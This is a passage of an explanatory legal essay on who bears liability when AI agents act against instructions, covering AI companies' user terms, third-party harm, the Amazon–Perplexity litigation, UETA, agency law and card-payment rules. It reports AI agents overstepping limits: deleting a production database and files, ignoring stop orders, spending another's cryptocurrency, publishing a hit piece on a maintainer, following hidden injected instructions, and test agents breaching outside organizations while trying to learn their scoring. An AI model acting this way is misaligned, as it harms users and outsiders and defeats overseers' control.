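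Cursor's agent was working under a rule against destructive Git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. Deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a Git command, so the rule did not literally apply, but a person would see that the reason for it applied even more strongly to something worse. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote the same thing and admitted it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

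Anthropic's constitution did cover the case in general terms. Claude should avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for would forbid if asked, and Crane would certainly have forbidden this one. Under the Model Spec's broader catch-all, OpenAI's models should err on the side of caution when a user's goals are unclear and minimize irreversible harm from misunderstandings. Together with the ban on leaving the agreed scope, this leaves very few actions that the Model Spec doesn't address at all, but its rules may be too general for the agent to recognize that they apply.

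General guidance depends on the model's judgment, which can fail in the same way as the rule. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, an OpenAI research model spent test cryptocurrency from someone else's wallet in an internal task, and the company concluded that a model might act on its own estimate of the harm without the owner's permission. Crane thinks written instructions to a model are only advisory. He wants the services that agents connect to, such as Railway, to enforce the limits themselves, for example by requiring an approval that an agent cannot give.

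Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for later. He had reached Claude through Cursor, so Anthropic's consumer terms probably did not apply, and any claim would start with Cursor's contract. PocketOS and its customers spent days rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Railway eventually recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway also extended its dashboard's 48-hour undo period to deletions made through its programming interface. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

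### Does "on your behalf" cover an unauthorized action?

Both companies' terms use the words "on your behalf", and Anthropic adds "based on your Inputs". Neither company defines these phrases, so it is debatable whether they cover a purchase or deletion that the user never authorized.

#### The argument that it falls outside

In ordinary English, buying eggs on a neighbor's behalf means that the neighbor asked for them. If the neighbor only wanted to know the price, the purchase was the buyer's own idea. Section 14 gives this reading some support, because OpenAI begins it with the user's decision about what "access, authority, and instructions" to give an agent, and then assigns responsibility. Mentioning authority would be strange if exceeding it made no difference.

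The phrase "made on your behalf" should also add something to the sentence, which suggests that an agent can make some transactions that are not on the user's behalf. If OpenAI had wanted users to answer for every transaction an agent makes, it could have written "transactions made by your dots".

Anthropic's definition also requires an Action to be based on the user's Inputs. The developer who lost 48,218 files had told Claude Code to leave them alone, so the deletion went against his Input. In a prompt injection, the decisive instruction comes from a stranger. It is hard to describe either action as based on what the user typed.

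#### The argument that it falls inside

"On your behalf" can also describe the agent's role, without implying that the user approved each step. A delivery driver who takes a wrong turn is still driving for the employer. Operator was running the journalist's errand, with his login and his card, when it bought the eggs. Instacart had no reason to think the order came from anyone else.

Anthropic's terms make this reading more persuasive. Users acknowledge that Actions may not "operate as you intended", and this warning would have little point if unintended actions were not Actions. The terms also make users responsible for "all Actions" and give broad examples of them, such as "system interactions", which do not depend on permission.

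"Based on your Inputs" may mean only that the user's request started the process. Baude did not ask for the deletion, but his request to renumber pages led to it. The word order helps Anthropic a little, because the label "Actions" comes before "based on your Inputs". The phrase may therefore describe how the product generally works, not limit which actions count. Anthropic also states that third-party content "may appear in Inputs", so an article that a user pastes in could count as the user's own Input, including any hidden instruction. That argument is weaker for a page the agent finds by itself.

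OpenAI's terms contain an ambiguity that could help the company. Users are responsible for "actions they take and content they share on your behalf". If "on your behalf" applies only to the content, users answer for every action an agent takes. The more natural reading applies it to both actions and content. The paragraph on payments does not have this ambiguity because it makes users responsible for "transactions made on your behalf".

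Users' duty of oversight, which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does, also suggests that OpenAI anticipated the agent might go further than users want.

#### Applying the two readings

| What the agent did | Why it might fall outside the wording | Why it might fall inside |
|---|---|---|
| Bought goods when the user asked for a search | The user wanted information, not goods | It was running the user's errand with the user's card |
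| Deleted files while renumbering or copying them | Deletion was no part of the request, or contradicted it | It was a failed attempt to do what the user asked |
| Followed a hidden instruction | It acted on an attacker's words and for the attacker's benefit | The user gave it the task and perhaps the text |
| Carried on after an order to stop | The user had withdrawn permission | It was still doing the task the user started |
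| Deleted a database to fix an unrelated fault | Nobody asked for the fix | It was trying to remove an obstacle to the assigned task |

The argument that the action falls inside seems stronger for botched attempts, such as the renumbered pages, and is stronger under Anthropic's terms than under OpenAI's. The argument that it falls outside is strongest when the agent obeyed an attacker or ignored an order to stop, because it is hard to say that the agent was still acting for the user. The egg purchase is a close case. OpenAI could say that the agent was clumsily trying to get the journalist his eggs, and he could say that he had only asked a question and was charged for a purchase.

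### What a user gains by winning the argument

Even if an arbitrator or judge agrees that a deletion was not an Action, at least two other clauses in Anthropic's terms still put the loss on the user. Users are responsible for "all activity under the account" through which they use the service. This sentence is in the section on permitted use, so it is harder to dismiss as a rule about shared passwords. Users also agree to use the services "solely at your own risk", and Anthropic excludes damages "in any way related to the Services". An agent's deletion of a folder is related to the service whether or not it counts as an Action.

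Under OpenAI's terms, an action outside Section 14 would still be subject to the general disclaimer and liability cap. A user who successfully argued that an action fell outside Section 14 would not be responsible for it under that clause. OpenAI would not become responsible either, because no other clause requires the company to pay for actions that users did not authorize.

The wording could still matter if the user has a claim outside the contract, such as negligence. OpenAI could no longer answer that the user had agreed to be responsible for the purchase. A user could also raise the point if OpenAI claimed that the transaction breached the terms. The law of agency has rules for agents who exceed their authority, but whether those rules apply to software is a separate question.

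### Responsibility without control

The terms therefore leave almost no contractual gap, even where the user could not stop the agent. The journalist was away from his computer when Operator placed the order. The developer would have had 103 seconds to notice that a script was deleting the wrong files, and Crane would have had nine seconds. Yue was watching and told her agent to stop, but it carried on. Lemkin's agent acted despite a freeze.

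The companies can reply that users who can't control an agent's actions still control its opportunities. Baude had a copy of his files, and the developer could have had one. The journalist could have let Operator search without logging in, on sites that allow it. This is a fair argument for holding users responsible for some of the loss, and many commenters on Reddit made a harsher version of it.

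But users can only limit access they know they are giving. The journalist wanted to share a login and didn't realize he was also sharing his credit cards. Crane believed his token could only manage domains. An experienced programmer might have checked, but most people who connect a mailbox to an agent will not know every action the connection allows.

Most of the fixes that followed the incidents were within the companies' control. Replit separated the databases, and Railway added an undo period that its dashboard already offered. OpenAI eventually put a security check in front of wallet payments. None of these changes required users to be more careful, though the right safeguard is easier to identify after an accident.

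Customers also depended on the companies' goodwill for help. Masad wrote that he contacted Lemkin after seeing his post, and Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. Both had an audience, or at least a story that attracted one. But publicity does not guarantee an offer of help. The developer's post about his 48,218 files drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, and in most of them people told him he should have made a backup.

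## Who answers to people who never accepted the terms?

An agent can also harm people who have no contract with the AI company, like the plumber in the earlier example, whom an agent called a thief in emails to his other customers. A contract binds only the parties that made it. The user and Anthropic can agree on which of them will pay for the harm those emails caused, but they can't waive the plumber's claim. The liability cap, the arbitration clause and the ban on class actions don't apply to him either.

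The plumber needs a legal claim of his own, such as negligence or defamation (a false statement that damages someone's reputation). The user terms can't take such a claim away, but they don't create one. Neither he nor the user can enforce a model specification.

### Who pays in the end

Suppose a court values the damage to the plumber's business at $30,000, and Anthropic spends $20,000 defending a lawsuit. If the plumber sues the user and wins, the user pays him $30,000 and, on a $20 plan, can recover at most $120 from Anthropic. If he sues Anthropic and wins, Anthropic pays him $30,000. It can then claim $50,000 from the user, covering the damages and its defense costs, under the indemnity in its US consumer terms, if a court enforces that clause.

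The plumber receives the same amount whether he sues the user or Anthropic, as long as the defendant can pay. If the user has only $10,000, the plumber can recover no more than that by suing only the user. If he wins against Anthropic, he gets his full $30,000, and Anthropic has a $50,000 claim against a user who can pay at most $10,000 of it. The indemnity therefore shifts the cost to the user only up to what the user can pay.

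OpenAI's individual users and Anthropic's UK consumers give no indemnity, so each company would need some other claim to get its money back from them. OpenAI, for example, could argue that the user had breached the duty of oversight.

The plumber would find it harder to win against Anthropic than against the user. The emails came from the user's account, under the user's name, so the user is the obvious defendant. To win against Anthropic, the plumber would have to show that the company itself was at fault or persuade a court to treat the agent's words as Anthropic's.

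### Customers of a business that uses AI

When a business uses an AI system to deal with its customers, those customers have a contract with the business but usually not with the company that made the model. The best-known ruling on this situation involves a chatbot that gave bad information but took no action.

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the site's chatbot suggested that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it, as DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* explains. Moffatt travelled at the ordinary price and then applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

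The airline admitted to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, that the chatbot's answer was "misleading" but said that Moffatt had received the correct information through the link, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* reports that the airline also argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation because it owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received C$650.88, essentially the difference between the fare he paid and the bereavement fare, according to Mondaq's *Airline Ordered to Compensate a BC Man*. Air Canada also had to pay interest and his filing fees.

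If the separate-entity argument had succeeded, Moffatt would have had no one to claim against, because a chatbot can't be sued and has no money. The argument about the link was more reasonable, and it resembles the AI companies' own rule that users must check output before relying on it. The tribunal answered, as Business Law Today summarizes it, that customers cannot be expected to check one part of a website against another. The ruling offers less help to an AI company's own users, because someone who accepts Anthropic's consumer terms has promised to check output, which Moffatt never did.

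Business Law Today also notes that this was not a court decision. Judges elsewhere are free to ignore it, and the sum was too small to justify much argument. Still, the reasoning would probably apply more strongly to an agent. A customer who reads a wrong answer can check it elsewhere before relying on it, but if an airline's agent cancels a booking by mistake, the booking is gone before the customer can check anything.

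A business in Air Canada's position might want to recover its loss from the company that supplied the model. OpenAI's Service Terms would not help much, since their indemnity for business customers covers intellectual property claims. The business would pay its customer and probably bear the loss itself.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

A California statute rules out an argument like Air Canada's. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

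The three verbs cover the AI company, the operator and the user. If the plumber sued in California, neither the user nor Anthropic could defend themselves by arguing that the agent wrote the emails on its own initiative.

AB 316 stops both the user and Anthropic from blaming the software, but it leaves them other defences. A defendant can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that someone else was at fault. The user could say that he told the agent to contact only the plumber, and that Anthropic trained a model that did not follow that instruction. Anthropic could say that he gave the agent his whole address book and never looked at what it sent.

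It also does not make anyone automatically liable. The plumber must still prove defamation or negligence. For agents, much will depend on how courts separate the forbidden defence from the permitted one about foreseeability, since the same evidence may support both "the agent did this on its own" and "we could not have predicted that the agent would do this". No reported ruling seems to have separated the two yet, and the law is less than a year old.

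### Websites that an agent enters

A shop is not a party to the contract between a user and an AI company, but unlike the plumber it often has its own contract with the user. Amazon's customers accept its Conditions of Use. Those terms require AI agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

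Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet that includes an optional agent, the Assistant. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, when a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The Assistant can shop inside the user's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that the Assistant did this without identifying itself, so Amazon couldn't distinguish it from a person.

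In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), dated 31 October, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop its Assistant from accessing customers' Amazon accounts, and it sued in November. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, and on a similar California statute. Perplexity's users had allowed the Assistant into their accounts but Amazon had not, so the court had to decide whose permission counted.

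#### Two answers on permission

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues, barring Comet's agent from users' Amazon accounts. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reports.

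The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the injunction on 4 August because it decided that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. It did not say that the user's permission outranked Amazon's refusal. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the court considered the Assistant a tool. Amazon's servers exchanged data with the browser on the user's machine and never directly with Perplexity's servers, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*.

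Amazon had argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers told the Assistant where to go. That is a serious argument, since the company that chooses the next click has considerable control over the visit. But the judges were more worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent, and courts traditionally resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favor of the accused.

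The court also kept its ruling narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying it was not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant in other contexts, including tort claims (civil claims for wrongs such as negligence). The court added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

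On those facts, the user's permission was enough to defeat the hacking claim against Perplexity, but Amazon does not have to let the agent in. A customer who sends an agent into a logged-in account may be breaking a contract with Amazon. In a comment on McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against users. Although the judges hoped to protect users, the ruling shifts legal risk toward them, as the AI companies' terms do.

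The Air Canada tribunal and the Ninth Circuit agreed that software cannot answer for its own actions. The tribunal treated it as the tool of the business that had put it on a website, and the Ninth Circuit treated it as the tool of the customer who gave it a task. An agent such as a dot is harder to classify. It works for a customer, as the Assistant does, but it runs on a cloud computer that OpenAI provides, so a shop's servers would exchange data with that computer instead of the user's own. A website could argue that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning doesn't cover this arrangement.

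Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does to help its users. He compares two older disputes. A court decided that customers of Cablevision's remote recording service made the copies themselves, because they pressed the button. In 2007 Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets. Goldman's understanding is that RMG kept helping the brokers after handing over the program. He suggests that the provider becomes the one who acts at some point, which no court has yet defined.

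#### Where the dispute stands

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that its own servers contradicted, and that Amazon now relies on contract law.

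Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). That would fit the appeals court's reasoning, because an employee is a person and can "access" a website. On 1 December the judge dismissed part of the suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet made a final decision on whether Perplexity is liable.

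Amazon has meanwhile used a quicker remedy against Meta. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's agent app, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the app. Customers who sent Muse to shop there received a notice that an unauthorized agent's access violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted. They had probably assumed that an app from a company of Meta's size was allowed to shop at Amazon. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. According to Constantin, Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords without seeing them.

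### People an agent writes about

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. The account belonged to an AI agent called "MJ Rathbun", which seems to have run on OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted Summer Yue's emails. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, closed the proposal. According to Shambaugh in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), the project requires a human who can show that they understand any new code, because agents had been flooding it with poor contributions.

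The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). It defended its code and accused him of discrimination and hypocrisy. It later apologized, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*.

Shambaugh had not accepted any AI company's terms, and the first difficulty for someone in his position is finding a defendant. According to Mossdorf in *WTF*, the agent's GitHub page described a crustacean and included crab emoji. A person must have set up the agent, and that person is the most likely to be liable, but the profile didn't help identify them. GitHub hosted the account, but US law generally protects a site from liability for what others post there. The model's maker would say it had no part in the post.

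Even if Shambaugh knew whom to sue, a defamation claim might fail. Calling someone prejudiced is often an opinion, and defamation law covers only false statements of fact. The claim would be much stronger if the agent had invented a criminal record for him.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the agent chose to write the post or a person told it to. In California, AB 316 makes this less important, since whoever used the agent couldn't argue in their defense that it acted autonomously. They could still argue that nobody would expect a coding agent to attack a volunteer over a rejected contribution. That argument was fairly good in February 2026 but is weaker now that the case is well known.

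OpenAI's new rule on side effects covers harm to other people, but it protects outsiders only if the model follows it. Professional discipline is another possible sanction. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* predicts that if agents started writing the magazine's articles or taking actuaries' exams, the profession would quickly identify and discipline the people behind them. That would be harder for an open-source project, which accepts work from strangers, than for a profession that knows its members' names.

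### Organizations reached during company tests

In the cases above, someone outside the AI company had put the system to work. In 2026, agents that AI companies were testing also reached outside organizations, including Hugging Face, the Australian Medicare portal and three organizations in a disclosure by Anthropic. In each case, the company had trained the model, set the task and run the agent. No customer had given instructions or accepted terms, so the company had no user to pass responsibility to.

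Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked a few days earlier. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Those agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and said it would rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

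On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

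Neither company could have cited its terms in reply, as it could with a customer's complaint. Both responded by publishing what had happened and changing how they worked, which may prevent another incident but does not compensate anyone for the last one.

In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reports that the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the attack probably did not prompt it.

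An organization that wanted compensation would have to bring its own claim. The CFAA fits these incidents awkwardly because it requires intentional access. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, the company might well count as the tool's user, but it could argue that it never intended its agents to leave the test. Negligence looks more promising because it depends on whether the company took reasonable care, not on what it intended, and Anthropic has admitted that it misconfigured its tests. If AB 316 applied, neither company could defend itself by saying that its agents acted autonomously. Either could still argue that the breach was unforeseeable, but that would be difficult for any test run after July, because by then both companies knew that their agents could reach real organizations.

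## Will the law hold users to these terms?

The user terms apply only between the user and the AI company, so a user who wants to undo an agent's purchase has to start with the shop and the bank. General contract and payment law governs those disputes. Whether a court would enforce Section 14 of OpenAI's Service Terms, or Anthropic's clause on "all Actions", matters only if the shop refuses to cancel the sale and the bank won't reverse the charge.

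Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a phone for no more than $250. The agent buys a $600 model with a card saved at an online shop and never asks for confirmation. The user sees the charge the next day and leaves the phone in its box when it arrives.

### Is the user bound by the purchase?

In the United States, the user is probably bound unless the shop had reason to suspect a mistake. The main source of law is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

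UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without human review. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about the deal or read its terms. The drafters explain in their notes that the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine. They treat the machine as a tool, so its actions count as those of the person using it.

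The drafters mostly had simpler machines in mind. One of their examples is a computer that orders goods when inventory meets conditions its owner has set. That order stays within the owner's limits, whereas buying the $600 phone broke the user's limit. The drafters also thought that software might one day learn from experience and rewrite its own instructions, and they left the courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

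Proskauer, a law firm, considers a very similar case, in which a tool told to buy running shoes for under $100 orders a £250 pair from the UK. It thinks the user is responsible by default under UETA, because the user most directly set the tool to work. But it sees a weakness in the drafters' reasoning, which assumes that a machine's programmers and its users want the same thing. A developer could build an agent that favors a partner shop, whose purchases would reflect the developer's intention more than the user's.

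A federal statute, the E-SIGN Act, also recognizes contracts made by electronic agents, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Proskauer notes that meeting this condition depends on the terms and on ordinary contract law. New York's statute doesn't mention electronic agents, so a court there might borrow from E-SIGN or UETA.

#### Correcting an error

UETA gives people a right to undo some mistakes. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a shop's automated order form can cancel the order if the form offered no chance to catch the error. The buyer must notify the shop promptly, return the goods or follow its instructions to destroy them, and not have benefited from them. A shop can't remove this right in its terms. The drafters wanted to encourage sellers to add confirmation screens, which protect them from this kind of cancellation.

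This right doesn't help the phone buyer, because it covers only errors that a person makes while dealing with the other side's machine, and here the buyer's own machine made the error. The drafters call that a system error and leave it to the general law of mistake. A person who mistypes an order therefore has a clearer right to cancel than one whose software gets the order wrong.

Another part of the same section may help users more in future. If buyer and seller agree on a procedure for detecting errors and one of them skips it, the other can cancel an order if the procedure would have caught the mistake in it. A signed payment mandate with a $250 limit might count as such a procedure. If the shop accepted the $600 order without checking the mandate, the user could argue that the shop must take the phone back. The shop could reply that the section covers only errors in transmission, and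 that the order arrived exactly as the agent sent it.

Under the general law of mistake, a person who was the only one mistaken about a contract can usually get out of it if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. They also must not have taken on the risk of the mistake. The phone buyer has a weak case, because $600 is a normal price for a phone and the shop knew nothing about the limit. The shop could also argue that anyone who lets software shop unsupervised accepts some risk of error. The buyer would have a stronger case if the order had been for 400 phones to a private address, because the shop would have had reason to suspect a mistake.

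In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the best-known case on trading software, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led its systems to fill some orders at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The Singapore Court of Appeal held that the exchange had no right to reverse them. To decide whether the trader who profited had known of a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer of the trader's software had known and intended. That approach suits a program that always responds the same way to the same input, but it is much harder to apply to a language model, whose developers never considered the particular purchase.

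#### The UN's model law

In 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. Like UETA, it is a template that has no force until a legislature enacts it. UNCITRAL published it with a guide that explains each article (UNCITRAL, 2025).

Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties to the contract have agreed on another procedure. That person can't avoid attribution just because the result was unexpected. In unclear cases, the guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. The phone buyer deployed the agent and stood to benefit from the purchase, but the AI company had much of the control.

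Article 7 attributes an order to a person, but the legal consequences, including liability, depend on other law. UNCITRAL also leaves intact any claim the user has against the company that supplied the system and any applicable consumer-protection law.

Under Article 8, which countries can leave out, the shop may not rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The phone buyer might meet the first condition, since the agent had a clear $250 limit, but not the second, since the shop never saw that limit. If the agent had sent the shop a mandate stating the limit, the buyer would probably meet both.

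UNCITRAL intends Article 8 to cover programming errors and interference by outsiders as well, so it could help a user whose agent followed a prompt injection. But the parties can agree otherwise, so a shop could exclude the article in its standard terms. The parties can't waive UETA's right to correct a typing error in this way.

Other bodies are building on the model law. A Commonwealth model law on digital trade is meant to help member states adopt UNCITRAL's model law and its other recent texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers, adopted model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting contract terms for businesses in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026), but the institute has not yet approved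 them.

#### The comparison with human agents

The law already has rules for people who act for others, such as an employee who orders supplies for a firm. The person who authorizes them is called the principal. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* reproduces parts of an influential summary of the American rules.

An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the action. Because of the $250 limit, the agent had no actual authority to buy the phone. Apparent authority exists when the shop reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent may act for the principal. The order came through the user's account with the user's saved card, so the shop has a good argument that the sale binds the user.

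The principal can also ratify an unauthorized act, which means accepting it afterwards. If the user learns what the agent did and starts using the phone anyway, the shop can treat the sale as approved. A user who objects to the purchase is therefore safer leaving the phone in its box and complaining quickly.

Another law firm's analysis, Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, predicts that courts will ask whether the person or company that deployed an AI agent authorized what it did. Agency law fits software imperfectly, though, because it requires both the principal and the agent to be persons, and the Restatement's drafters treated computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Actual authority also depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and it isn't clear that a language model has beliefs.

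Treating an AI agent as a human agent would also make the user responsible for its actions without giving the user the remedies a principal normally has. A human agent owes the principal a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the principal's interests, as Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains. An employee who buys a $600 phone against instructions may have to compensate the employer. An AI agent can't owe that duty or pay compensation. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) still finds agency law useful for deciding who is liable when software exceeds its authority, because agency law directly addresses outsiders such as the shop, but it warns against treating AI systems as if they were people.

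A user could argue instead that the AI company is the user's legal agent and the software is the company's tool. But the company never agreed to act as the user's agent, and some business terms deny any agency relationship. Courts don't have to accept a contract's label if the facts point the other way, but no court seems to have applied this theory to a consumer's AI agent. No reported US decision seems to settle whether a consumer is bound by a purchase that an AI agent made against instructions.

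### Can the user get the money back?

A European buyer of the phone may be able to return it without arguing about the agent's authority. EU and UK consumers can withdraw from most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for return postage. American buyers have no such general right and depend on the shop's own policy. The European right has exceptions, including accommodation for specific dates, so it would not help the earlier user whose agent booked a cottage for the wrong week.

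If the shop refuses a refund, the user can ask the bank to reverse the payment. ConductAtlas (2026) observed in June that no platform involved in agents' purchases had published terms specifically addressing whether linking a card authorizes whatever the agent buys. In November, OpenAI told users in Section 14 to take errors to the bank, but that doesn't determine what the bank must do.

#### American cards and bank transfers

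Under the Truth in Lending Act, a credit-card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use. Use is unauthorized only if the person using the card is not the cardholder and has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder gets no benefit from the use.

If the AI agent is only a tool, the bank can say that the cardholder used the card, just as if they had clicked the button themselves. If the law treats it like a human agent, the bank can say that the agent had apparent authority. The cardholder might lose the $600 either way. Keeping the phone would further weaken their claim, since they would seem to have benefited from the purchase.

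An American appeals court ruled on a similar problem with a human agent in *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991). A company let a pilot use its fuel card, and he charged about $89,000 to it for charter flights that the company said it had not authorized. The court held the company liable because the fuel sellers reasonably believed that the pilot was allowed to use the card. A shop that receives an order from a customer's logged-in account is in much the same position as those sellers.

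Debit cards and bank transfers fall under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and a federal rule called Regulation E, which define an unauthorized transfer as one that another person starts without actual authority and that does not benefit the consumer. This seems to help the phone buyer, because apparent authority isn't enough. But the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or login. Under the official commentary, a consumer who lends a card to a relative or colleague is fully liable if that person spends more than the consumer allowed, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person no longer has permission.

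By that reasoning, giving an agent a card counts as authorizing everything it buys, even purchases above the limit. The user can argue that the exclusion covers a "person" and that software isn't one. But if the software isn't a person, the bank can again argue that the user made the transfer. A user who wants to withdraw an agent's access should tell the bank as well as the agent, because telling only the agent may not protect the user.

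The case is different if a hidden instruction makes the agent send the card number to a criminal, who then spends $600. Another person has used the card without authority, and the user gets no benefit from the spending. The bank should treat that as ordinary fraud, though it could argue about how the criminal got the number.

American law also lets credit-card holders dispute billing errors within 60 days of the statement, including charges for goods they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. The phone buyer could refuse the parcel and raise a dispute. The shop would answer that it sent the phone that was ordered, and would probably win if the order binds the buyer. Card companies can be more generous than the law requires, as American Express has been with purchases by AI agents.

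#### European payments

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which has applied since 2018, treats a payment as authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If a customer denies having authorized a payment, the bank must prove that they did, and a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. UK law has similar rules.

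A customer can lose up to €50 (£35 in the UK) when someone else uses their lost, stolen or misappropriated card, or the whole amount if they were grossly negligent. But if the bank did not require strong authentication (two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint), the customer loses nothing unless they committed fraud.

If the shop charged €600 to the saved card without a security check such as a fingerprint scan, and the payment was unauthorized, the user gets everything back, even after carelessly sharing a login. If the user passed a fingerprint check that showed €600, the bank will almost certainly treat the payment as authorized. The outcome is less clear if the agent read the security code from the user's mailbox and entered it. The bank could argue that the user was grossly negligent, but a user who connected the mailbox so that the agent could sort emails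 might not have foreseen this.

Banks will argue that saving a card and giving an agent access amounted to consent. Even if they are right, the directive may entitle the user to a refund. A customer has eight weeks to claim back an authorized payment that the shop initiated, if the authorization did not state an exact amount and the charge was more than the customer could reasonably have expected. If the only authorization was the user's general permission to the agent, it stated no exact amount, and a €600 charge is well above a €250 limit. The drafters probably had hotels and car-rental firms in mind, and no court seems to have considered this argument in a case involving an AI agent.

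| How the user paid | User's loss if the agent's access counts as authorization | User's loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card | $600 | $50 at most |
| US debit card | $600 | Usually $50 at most if the user reports it promptly, but more after a delay |
| EU card | €600, unless the general-permission argument works | Nothing if the bank skipped strong authentication, otherwise usually €50 at most |

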